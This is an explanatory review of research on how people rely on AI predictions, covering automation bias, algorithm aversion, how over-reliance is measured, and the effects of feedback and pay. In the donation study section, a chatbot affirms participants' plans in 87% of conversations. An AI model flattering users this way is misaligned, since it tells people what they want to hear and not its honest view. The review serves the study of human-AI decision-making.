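# How feedback and payment incentives shape human reliance on AI predictions

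## What it means to rely on an AI prediction

Research on human reliance on AI studies how people use a machine's prediction when the final decision is theirs. The prediction may come from a formula that scores a defendant's risk of arrest, a program that classifies images, or a chatbot. People sometimes accept wrong predictions and sometimes reject correct ones. Two ways to try to reduce these mistakes are to change the feedback people get on their results and to change how they are paid for them.

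In a typical experiment, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, gave online workers short profiles of real defendants from Pennsylvania, with their demographics, current charge and criminal history. The workers had to judge whether police would arrest each person again within three years of release. Suppose a worker puts the chance at 40% and answers "no". She then sees a statistical model's estimate, 78%, and its answer, "yes". She can keep her answer, move her estimate part of the way toward the model's, or adopt the model's answer completely.

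It is not obvious which she should do. On test data, the models in this experiment gave the right yes/no answer in 66% of cases, about as good as many of the tools that courts use. The researchers told participants that the model was well calibrated, meaning, for example, that out of 100 defendants with an estimate of 78%, police arrest about 78 again. She cannot tell whether her defendant is one of those 78 or one of the other 22.

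### Reliance and its two errors

In this literature, a prediction is an estimate of something the person cannot yet check. It may be a number (78%) or a label (re-arrest). It becomes advice when it goes to someone who makes the final decision. Reliance is whether that person then accepts it, moves toward it or ignores it.

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it, but only if they know what the person would have answered alone. Someone who sees a prediction of 78% and then answers "yes" might have answered "yes" anyway. An earlier re-arrest experiment with 531 laypeople showed some of them the prediction immediately and had others answer before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses the data but includes only the people who answered first.

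In the simplest definition, over-reliance is following a prediction that turns out to be wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses this definition and reports a pilot study on lending decisions in which participants followed 62% of the incorrect recommendations that came without an explanation. Under-reliance is rejecting a prediction when following it would have led to a better result.

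The simple definition depends on hindsight. If the worker switches to "yes" at 78% and the defendant stays out of jail, her answer was wrong, but she may well have made the right choice given what she knew. Over-reliance therefore has a second sense, which is following the AI where one's own judgment would have done better over many similar cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this sense and compares people with a rational agent who maximises her expected payoff. The comparison separates how much people follow the AI overall from whether they can tell when its judgment is better than theirs. In the re-arrest data, answering before seeing the AI's prediction seemed to improve people's overall level of reliance, but did not necessarily make them better at telling these cases apart.

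### Why trust is a different thing

Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how good the machine is, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In the standard account, which comes from engineering, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes a chain in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action (reliance). Reliance also depends on other factors, such as an operator's confidence in her own skill. She may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it isn't worth the effort.

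Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often, and on which cases, the machine is right. The second half of that definition does a lot of work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 defendants and Ruth, working alone, is right on 60. They disagree on 40 cases. The model has the right answer on 25 of those and Ruth on 15. (On the remaining 60 they agree, and are both right 45 times.)

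If Ruth trusts the model completely and switches to its answer every time they disagree, she ends with 70 right answers, having given up 15 correct ones of her own. If she never switches, she stays at 60. If she trusts the model only moderately but has noticed a type of defendant on whom it does badly, she might switch on 27 of the 40 disagreements, 22 times correctly and 5 times wrongly, and finish with 77. She would report less trust on a questionnaire than if she always switched, but she would get seven more cases right. Had she switched on 27 disagreements picked at random, she could have expected only about 67 right answers, even though her trust score and rate of switching might have been the same.

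Lee and See define overtrust as trust above the machine's real capability, distrust as trust below it, and "resolution" as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. They call the resulting behaviour misuse or disuse, older terms that correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance. Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who refused to use automatic controllers that could have helped them.

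### Automation bias

Psychologists first studied over-reliance systematically in settings like these. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and the classic experiments used simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one with 80 students. Each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Some students had an aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the instruments never did.

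The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and therefore watched the gauges themselves. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. A second experiment, with 144 students, found that adding a co-pilot reduced neither type of error.

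High trust does not explain this well. The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so if anything they underrated it, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. The aid still helped on balance, since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

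### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies on forecasting. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted past students' performance as a percentile of their class. They knew that a statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same information. Before the paid part, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

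Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Their confidence in the model fell from a little over 3 on a five-point scale to about 2.5, while seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even among them, the preference for the model dropped, although the drop could have been due to chance in one of the four experiments that could test this.

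Seeing the model perform also made people less willing to use it in a task where its advantage was much bigger. Participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. The same thing happened when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own. However, a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

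### Algorithm appreciation

Many readers took the 2015 paper to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its label. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average of other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm just averaged those guesses.

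Weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. It was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and even for guesses about who would find whom attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected human advice to get more weight.

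The preference for algorithms has limits. When participants were asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than laypeople's when the advice came from an algorithm.

### How the three fit together

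The two forecasting papers conflict less than readers might expect from their titles. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found aversion among people who had seen the algorithm make a mistake, whereas Logg and colleagues (2019) studied people who had not. Before any feedback, participants in the 2015 studies preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. The comparison also matters, because most of the 2019 experiments set algorithms against other people's advice, which people discount in favour of their own opinion.

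"Appreciation" is also relative. In another experiment, participants learned that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, which is a good reason to drop their own guesses almost entirely. They moved 34% of the way toward the algorithm's estimate. That was more than the 24% they moved toward a single stranger's, but they still relied on the algorithm far too little.

Automation bias arises in a different kind of work. The students in the simulator had a continuous joystick task and an aid that was usually right, and checking the aid took attention. The admissions forecasters had nothing else to do, and their model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so almost every piece of feedback showed them an error. It seems quite possible that the same person would ignore the gauges in the first setting and abandon the model in the second. None of these experiments used a chatbot, and how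 far their results apply to one would have to be tested.

### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback means learning the right answer after each decision. Some experiments show it alongside the person's own answer, some alongside the machine's, and some alongside both. An overall score gives only a total, such as 11 right out of 15, so a person can learn how accurate she or the machine is without learning which decisions either got wrong. The simulator students received this kind of overall performance feedback after each practice flight.

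Stated accuracy is information about the machine that people get before they use it. It can be a figure ("right in 66% of cases"), a general warning like the one the simulator students heard, or the machine's reputation. The forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies read that their model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

### Kinds of payment

A flat fee is the same whatever the person answers. Accuracy pay depends on whether the final answer is right; in the re-arrest experiment, one group earned $0.27 for each correct prediction. A penalty for errors takes away more money as mistakes grow. A mild version is a shrinking bonus, such as $1 for a perfect airline ranking, reduced by 15 cents for each rank of error. In a tournament, pay depends on doing better than other participants. An independence bonus is extra money for answering correctly without accepting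 the machine's answer.

Payment for accuracy can reward some correct answers more than others. Fogliato and colleagues paid some participants $0.36 for correctly predicting an arrest and $0.18 for correctly predicting none. Someone who believes the chance of arrest is *p* expects 0.36*p* from answering "yes" and 0.18(1 − *p*) from answering "no", so she maximizes her expected pay by answering "yes" whenever *p* is above one third. Another group received the reverse amounts, which raises the threshold to two thirds. A participant who puts the chance at 50% should therefore answer "yes" under the first scheme and "no" under the second, even though her belief about the defendant is the same.

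### Why the two levers differ

Suppose a worker thinks her own answer has a chance *s* of being right and the AI's has a chance *q*, and a right answer pays *b*. She then expects to gain an average of *b*(*q* − *s*) by switching to the AI's answer. Outcome feedback can turn this expected gain into a loss because it changes her estimates of *q* and *s*. Raising *b* makes the better option more valuable without changing which one it is.

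Higher pay can still change behaviour by making it worthwhile to think harder. If two more minutes with the file would raise her own chance of being right by ten percentage points, those minutes are worth 2.7 cents at $0.27 per correct answer and 27 cents at ten times the rate. An independence bonus works differently because it adds money only when she keeps her own answer. If the bonus is large enough, she can expect to earn more by keeping her answer even when she thinks the machine's is more likely to be right.

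The re-arrest experiment tested feedback and payment at different times. Some participants saw outcomes during the first 15 cases, and the pay scheme applied to the next 15, when nobody saw outcomes. In practice the two can overlap, because a payment rule can also change how confident people are in their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues varied only the payment rule, paying some forecasters for landing within 5 percentiles of the truth and others for landing within 20, which is far easier. People with the easy target were more confident in their own forecasts than those under the stricter rules (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) and about equally confident in the model, and they were less likely to choose the model.

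## How experiments measure over-reliance and under-reliance

To find out whether feedback or pay has changed how much participants rely on an AI, researchers need to know what the participants would have answered without it. They can ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, compare them with people who never see the advice, or let them choose whether to use the AI. The design determines which errors researchers can observe.

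### Answering first

In most experiments, people answer twice. A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation, and must pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that they read the explanation. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system.

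If people answer both before and after seeing the AI's answer, researchers can distinguish a person who changed her mind from one who agreed with the AI all along. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the AI's answer.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can change how people treat that advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, some participants recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. They agreed with the AI less often than participants who saw its findings at the start, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore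 underestimate how often people would follow an AI whose answer they see from the start, as they often do with AI summaries in search engines.

### Advice from the start

Other experiments show the case and the advice together and ask for a single answer. This is closer to how people use many real systems, but a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers can partly address this by giving a separate group the same cases without advice. Suppose 45% of that group answer "yes" to a case, and 65% of the group with advice do. The advice then moved a net total of about 20 people in every 100 toward "yes". The researchers can't tell which people changed their answers or detect changes that cancel out. The result would look the same if the advice had moved 25 people toward "yes" and five away from it.

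Comparisons between the two designs can easily be misleading. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice from the start and another answered before seeing it. Agreement with correct advice looked higher in the group that saw it from the start. But when the AI was right, 89% of the answer-first group's initial answers already matched its advice. Once the researchers took these cases into account, the answer-first group agreed with the AI more.

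The rate of reliance that an experiment measures depends on the order in which people see the evidence, as well as on the AI. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that people agreed more with AI summaries of user reviews when the summary came before the reviews. When it came afterwards, they often did not revise their opinion at all.

### Delegating and asking for help

In a delegation experiment, people decide whether to solve a case themselves or hand it to an AI, usually without seeing what the AI would answer. Participants in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) made this choice on 30 trials, ten in each of three tasks, and picked from a pool of ten AIs that could include bad ones. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people playing a negotiation game could let an AI take a turn for them, and they could read its reasons but not veto its move. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, forecasters made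 one choice to delegate or not for all ten students.

Delegation shows how well people expect the AI to perform compared with themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to hand over the decision. Researchers can't learn from delegation whether people would have recognised a bad answer, because people who delegate never get the chance to reject one.

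The experimenters also have no record of how the participant would have done on the cases she delegated. Suppose she gets 80% of the cases she keeps right, and the AI gets 70% of the delegated cases right. Delegating may still have been a good decision, even though the AI's accuracy was lower than hers, because if she handed over the cases she found hardest, she might have gotten only half of them right herself. To check this, the experimenters would need her own answers to the delegated cases, or at least other people's.

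Experiments can also let people choose whether to consult the AI on each case. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call this "on demand" advice, as opposed to advice shown immediately, after a first answer or after a delay. The number of requests is a measure of reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) records it in one experiment, along with how often people decline to answer. But people who consult the AI only when they are stuck will probably accept most of its advice, even if they rely on it little overall, so their rate of agreement after a request can't be compared with the rate for people who see advice on every case.

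### Agreement, switching and wrong advice

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Ana and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 50, only Ana on 10, only the AI on 25, and neither on 15. Ana therefore gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 75.

Ana and the AI disagree on 35 questions. After seeing the AI's advice, Ana switches to its answer on 15 of the 25 questions where the AI is right, and on 4 of the 10 where she was right. She keeps her answer whenever they agree. Her final score is 50 + 15 + 6 = 71, which counts the 50 questions they both got right, the 15 where she switched to the AI's correct answer, and the 6 where she kept her own correct answer.

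| Measure | Calculation | Ana's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all final answers | 84/100 = 0.84 |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 19/35 = 0.54 |
| Share of wrong recommendations followed | Final answers that match a wrong recommendation ÷ all wrong recommendations | 19/25 = 0.76 |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a correct recommendation ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the AI was right | 15/25 = 0.60 |
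| Relative self-reliance | Correct first answers kept ÷ cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong | 6/10 = 0.60 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives all of these formulas except the one for the share of wrong recommendations followed. It also gives a formula for accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Ana's accuracy on those cases is 21/35, or 0.60.

Ana's agreement fraction is high mainly because she and the AI gave the same answer to 65 questions before she saw any advice. The switch fraction leaves those questions out, but it counts good and bad switches alike. If Ana had switched on ten questions where the AI was right and nine where she was right, her switch fraction would still be 19/35, but her final score would be 61 instead of 71.

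Ana followed 76% of the wrong recommendations. On 15 of those 19 questions, she had made the same mistake before she saw the advice, and on the other four, the AI led her to give up a correct answer. Researchers can calculate the share of wrong recommendations followed without collecting a first answer, so it is convenient when advice appears from the start, but it can't separate these two situations. The lending pilot in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* used this measure, so its figure of 62% includes an unknown number of people who would have made the same bad loan decision alone.

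Some researchers skip these measures and compare accuracy directly, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes. By that test, the AI helped Ana improve from 60 to 71. She still did worse than the AI alone (75), and much worse than if she had picked the right answer in every disagreement (85). Accuracy is the most common measure in the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Sixteen reported it, while 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

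### The paired measures

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the last two measures in the table. Both exclude every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because such cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. Ana's relative AI reliance of 0.60 means she under-relied on 40% of the questions where the AI could have corrected her. Her relative self-reliance, also 0.60, means she over-relied on 40% of the questions where it could have misled her.

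The two numbers should be read together. A person who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores 0 and 1. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores 0.30 and 0.70 on average. The numbers add up to 1 in all three cases, so a total above 1, such as Ana's 1.2, suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad.

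Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a text classifier, and earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a base payment of €5.83. Half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Without these highlights, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. With them, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, while relative self-reliance stayed about the same at 69%.

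The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures for that group add up to almost exactly 1, which is what random switching would produce. A simpler reading is that participants mostly stuck with their first answers, and so kept the correct ones along with the incorrect ones. The highlights may have helped a little, since the total with them was about 1.08. (Dermatologists classifying skin lesions were even more attached to their first answers, with relative AI reliance of 10% and relative self-reliance of 86%, according to Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.)

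A single score that combines over-reliance and under-reliance can improve even if people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

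Another practical weakness of the paired measures is that each uses only a fraction of the data. A participant who judges 55% of reviews correctly on her own, and sees eight correct and eight incorrect recommendations, has only about four cases in which correct advice could help her and four in which incorrect advice could hurt her. One changed answer moves the corresponding score by about 25 percentage points. Averages over many participants are much more dependable than any one person's score.

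### When the answer is a number

For numerical estimates, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A worker first puts the chance of re-arrest at 40%, then revises it to 59% after seeing the model's prediction of 78%. She has moved 19 of the 38 points between her first estimate and the model's, so her weight of advice is 0.5.

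The formula gives extreme or undefined scores when the first estimate is very close or equal to the advice. Someone who starts at 77%, receives advice of 78% and ends at 80% scores 3. Had they started at 78%, the formula would divide by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes cases with a gap of less than five units and limits the remaining scores to between 0 and 1. Fogliato and colleagues instead used each participant's median score, which a few extreme values hardly affect.

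These decisions can change the result. In the *Strategic Advice* experiment, the average weight participants gave to advice from a human expert was 0.44. Another estimate from the same rounds, which counted rounds with large gaps more heavily, was 0.55. For advice from participants' personal AI, the two estimates were 0.41 and 0.55. When two experiments report slightly different weights, part of the difference may come from how the weights were calculated.

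Groups that behave very differently can also have the same average weight of advice. A mean of 0.5 might describe a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or one in which half adopt it and half ignore it. Weight of advice, like switch fraction, does not measure whether the final estimate was better than the first.

### The problem with hindsight

Measures that sort advice into right and wrong depend on hindsight, as the simplest definition does. Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that this can penalise sensible decisions. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient happened to have a bad outcome. They also describe two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results, following the AI was appropriate in one case and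 inappropriate in the other, although no lender could have told the applications apart.

Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means that a person follows the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. This expectation can depend on the case. For example, experienced photographers usually let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know its settings are unreliable.

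The objection carries most weight in forecasting tasks, because re-arrest and loan default depend partly on events that nobody could have predicted.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Ana's results also show that two ways of measuring reliance can contradict each other. She would have scored 75 by always following the AI, which suggests that she relied on it too little. But she also followed 76% of its wrong recommendations, which the simplest definition counts as heavy over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the same contradiction appears in published studies.

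One way to measure over-reliance and under-reliance is to compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. She sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. She knows how often each tends to be right in similar cases, but not whether either is right this time. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two answers differ. A person over-relies on the AI if their own reliance level is higher than hers, and under-relies if it is lower.

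Suppose 20 of Ana's 35 disagreements with the AI involve short case files and 15 involve long ones. The AI is right on 19 of the short files but only six of the long ones, where Ana is right on the other nine. A rational decision-maker who knows these rates follows the AI on short files and Ana's first answer on long ones, and scores 50 + 19 + 9 = 78. She still follows one wrong recommendation and rejects six correct ones. In hindsight, these are seven errors, but she could not have avoided them with the information she had.

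The rational decision-maker switches 20 times and Ana switches 19 times, so her level of reliance is nearly perfect, but she switches on the wrong questions. Someone who switched 19 times, always on short files, could expect to score 77.1. Of the seven points between Ana's score and the rational score, 0.9 come from how often she switches and 6.1 from which questions she switches on. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the most that a rational person could gain over the better of the human alone and the AI alone, which here is 78 − 75 = 3 points.

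Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would probably have achieved little.

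In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers. So participants had little chance of beating the AI, however well they used it.

The method is harder to apply when every case is a different text, because the data can't show how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues calculated an upper limit, which treats each outcome as knowable from the case, and a lower limit, which groups similar cases together. Their main results use the upper limit, though they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions. For Ana, the upper limit would be 85, the score for perfect choice. Using it brings back some of the hindsight the method is meant to remove. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't directly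 apply to a worker who moves from 40% to 59%.

### Setting the AI's error rate

Experimenters usually decide in advance how often the AI will be wrong. A model that is right 86% of the time makes only about two mistakes in 16 cases, too few to measure over-reliance well. The face-matching researchers suspected this problem when they found no significant difference for incorrect advice.

One solution is to simulate the AI's advice, as seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did. Another is to run a real model and select cases according to whether it got them right. In the lending pilot, the model was 85% accurate, but the researchers chose 12 loan applications of which it got eight right. They also included one AI mistake in the three practice cases so that participants would learn that the AI could be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier with 86% accuracy and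 chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them.

Fogliato and colleagues controlled how often the AI agreed with participants instead of how accurate it was. They found hard cases on which two equally accurate models gave opposite answers, and showed whichever answer the design required. They could make the AI agree with a participant on nine, five or one of ten hard cases and still say truthfully that every prediction came from a well-calibrated model.

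Selecting which cases participants see changes how much they should rely on the AI. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' group without highlights were right 55.5% of the time on their own, so on average they had good reason to ignore the AI. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless described these participants' low relative AI reliance as severe under-reliance.

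At the AI's normal accuracy, the same behaviour would be a serious mistake. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's and they switched at the same rates as in the experiment, they would get about 65% of reviews right, compared with 86% if they always followed the AI. Participants did not know whether the AI was performing at its normal accuracy, because the researchers gave them no accuracy figure and no feedback during the 16 reviews. A participant could reasonably have assumed that the AI was usually right and followed it, even though half of its advice was wrong.

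### When ratings and behaviour part

Questionnaires are much easier to run than any of these designs, but what people report about an AI only partly predicts their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a finding that radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much.

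*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a chatbot in a donation experiment. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 of real money and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice. The researchers recruited 600 people, including 150 who acted as human advisers, and told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI.

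Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing by a similar margin. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in the amounts given was statistically significant. Each average has a margin of error of about £4, so a modest effect is still possible.

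The content of the advice may explain much of this. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so people who trusted the AI more did not get a very different recommendation. The AI also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the same model was asked directly how to split the money, without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. If it had recommended that in the conversations, the higher trust might have affected donations.

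Because no donation is objectively correct, Maier and colleagues could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance in this experiment. They could only measure whether advice changed what people did, and a trust questionnaire would have been misleading about that.

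## How people decide whether to accept a prediction when they never learn the outcome

People often never find out whether the AI predictions they use were right. A college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice will never see how that applicant would have done there, and an investor may wait decades to learn whether a recommendation was good. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may never get a definite answer. These users have to judge the AI by other cues, mainly whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure of, how confident they are themselves, how hard the task is, and how confident the AI appears.

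### Agreement on cases people feel sure of

If a model keeps agreeing with people on cases where they are certain, they may conclude that it is accurate and follow it on cases where they are unsure. Lu and Yin (2021) tested this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* by asking online workers to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, a worker read 22 facts about the pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then made a final prediction. Workers earned a base payment, plus $1 if their final prediction on one randomly chosen case was right.

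In the first experiment, 301 workers judged cases without ever learning the outcomes. They started with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. On each case, at least 80% of the pilot participants had given the same answer, but this majority answer was wrong on six of the 20. Lu and Yin set the model's predictions by hand, so that one group saw a model that matched the majority on all 20 cases, another saw one that matched on 14, and a third saw one that matched on eight. All three models were right on exactly 14 cases. The three groups then saw identical predictions on ten cases that people tended to be unsure about.

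Workers who had seen the most agreement followed the model more on the ten uncertain cases than those who had seen the least, with a switch fraction about half a standard deviation higher. They also thought the model was more accurate and more reliable, although its real accuracy was the same. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The model that agreed least was arguably the most useful of the three. It was right on all six cases that the majority got wrong, so it could have corrected mistakes that people did not suspect, but it was also wrong on six cases that the majority got right. The model that always agreed made the same six mistakes as the majority, so it could not have corrected any of them.

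Agreement can still be a sensible cue. Suppose a person is right on a share *c* of the yes-or-no cases she feels sure about, the model is right on a share *a* of them, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on a share

*ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *c*) + *a*(2*c* − 1)

If a person is right 95% of the time when she feels sure, she will agree with a 90% accurate model in 86% of those cases and with a 60% accurate model in 59%. That gap is large enough to notice fairly quickly. If she is right only 70% of the time, as the majority was in this experiment, the figures are 66% and 54%. If she is right half the time, she will agree with both models equally often and learn nothing about their accuracy from how often they agree with her.

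The formula fails if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases and under-rely on models that could correct those biases. Agreement on cases that people feel sure about may also be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on the cases where they need help.

In the second experiment, 466 new workers also learned, before the ten uncertain cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20. They followed the more accurate model more, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect overall. Among workers who saw the 80% figure, those whose model had agreed with them more often seemed to rely on it slightly less, although this difference could be due to chance.

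Lu and Yin suggest that a worker who has often disagreed with a model, and then learns that it is usually right, starts to doubt herself. The arithmetic supports this doubt. If the model was right on 16 of 20 cases and she disagreed with it on ten, she was right on at most 14. If she disagreed on only four, she was right on at least 12 and possibly all 20.

A third experiment, with 402 workers, was designed to keep agreement with the model constant while varying how sure people felt when they agreed or disagreed with it. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about reduced reliance, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where they agreed. If most of the agreement came on cases they were unsure about, confident disagreement made no measurable difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who lack confidence in a task may therefore miss a warning sign. The evidence is weaker than in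 the other two experiments because actual agreement differed between the groups. Lu and Yin dealt with this by excluding the 94 workers who had agreed with the model most often, but selecting people by what they did during an experiment can undo the benefits of random assignment.

Agreement with a person's own judgment may also matter less in other tasks. It had little influence in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment, which set levels of agreement in advance. But Yang (2026), in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, found large effects on trust in four experiments with 859 physical education teachers, coaches and students. Participants judged a hypothetical scenario and then saw an AI recommendation that either matched or contradicted their judgment. In the first experiment, trust was about one standard deviation lower after a contradiction. In the fourth, contradiction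 lowered trust by 0.81 points when the AI gave no rationale but by only 0.18 points when it gave one. The scenarios had no established right answer, so participants may have been reasonable to trust the AI less after a contradiction, and the rationale may have kept their trust higher than the AI deserved.

### When a chatbot argues for its answer

People can ask a chatbot questions and examine its reasons, which might help them recognise bad advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered all of them alone and then discussed five with a chatbot, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the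 wrong answer with others. The researchers measured how often it changed people's minds.

Participants learned to tell a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong only when they saw the correct answers. Among participants who never saw them, the chatbot that was always wrong was persuasive 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

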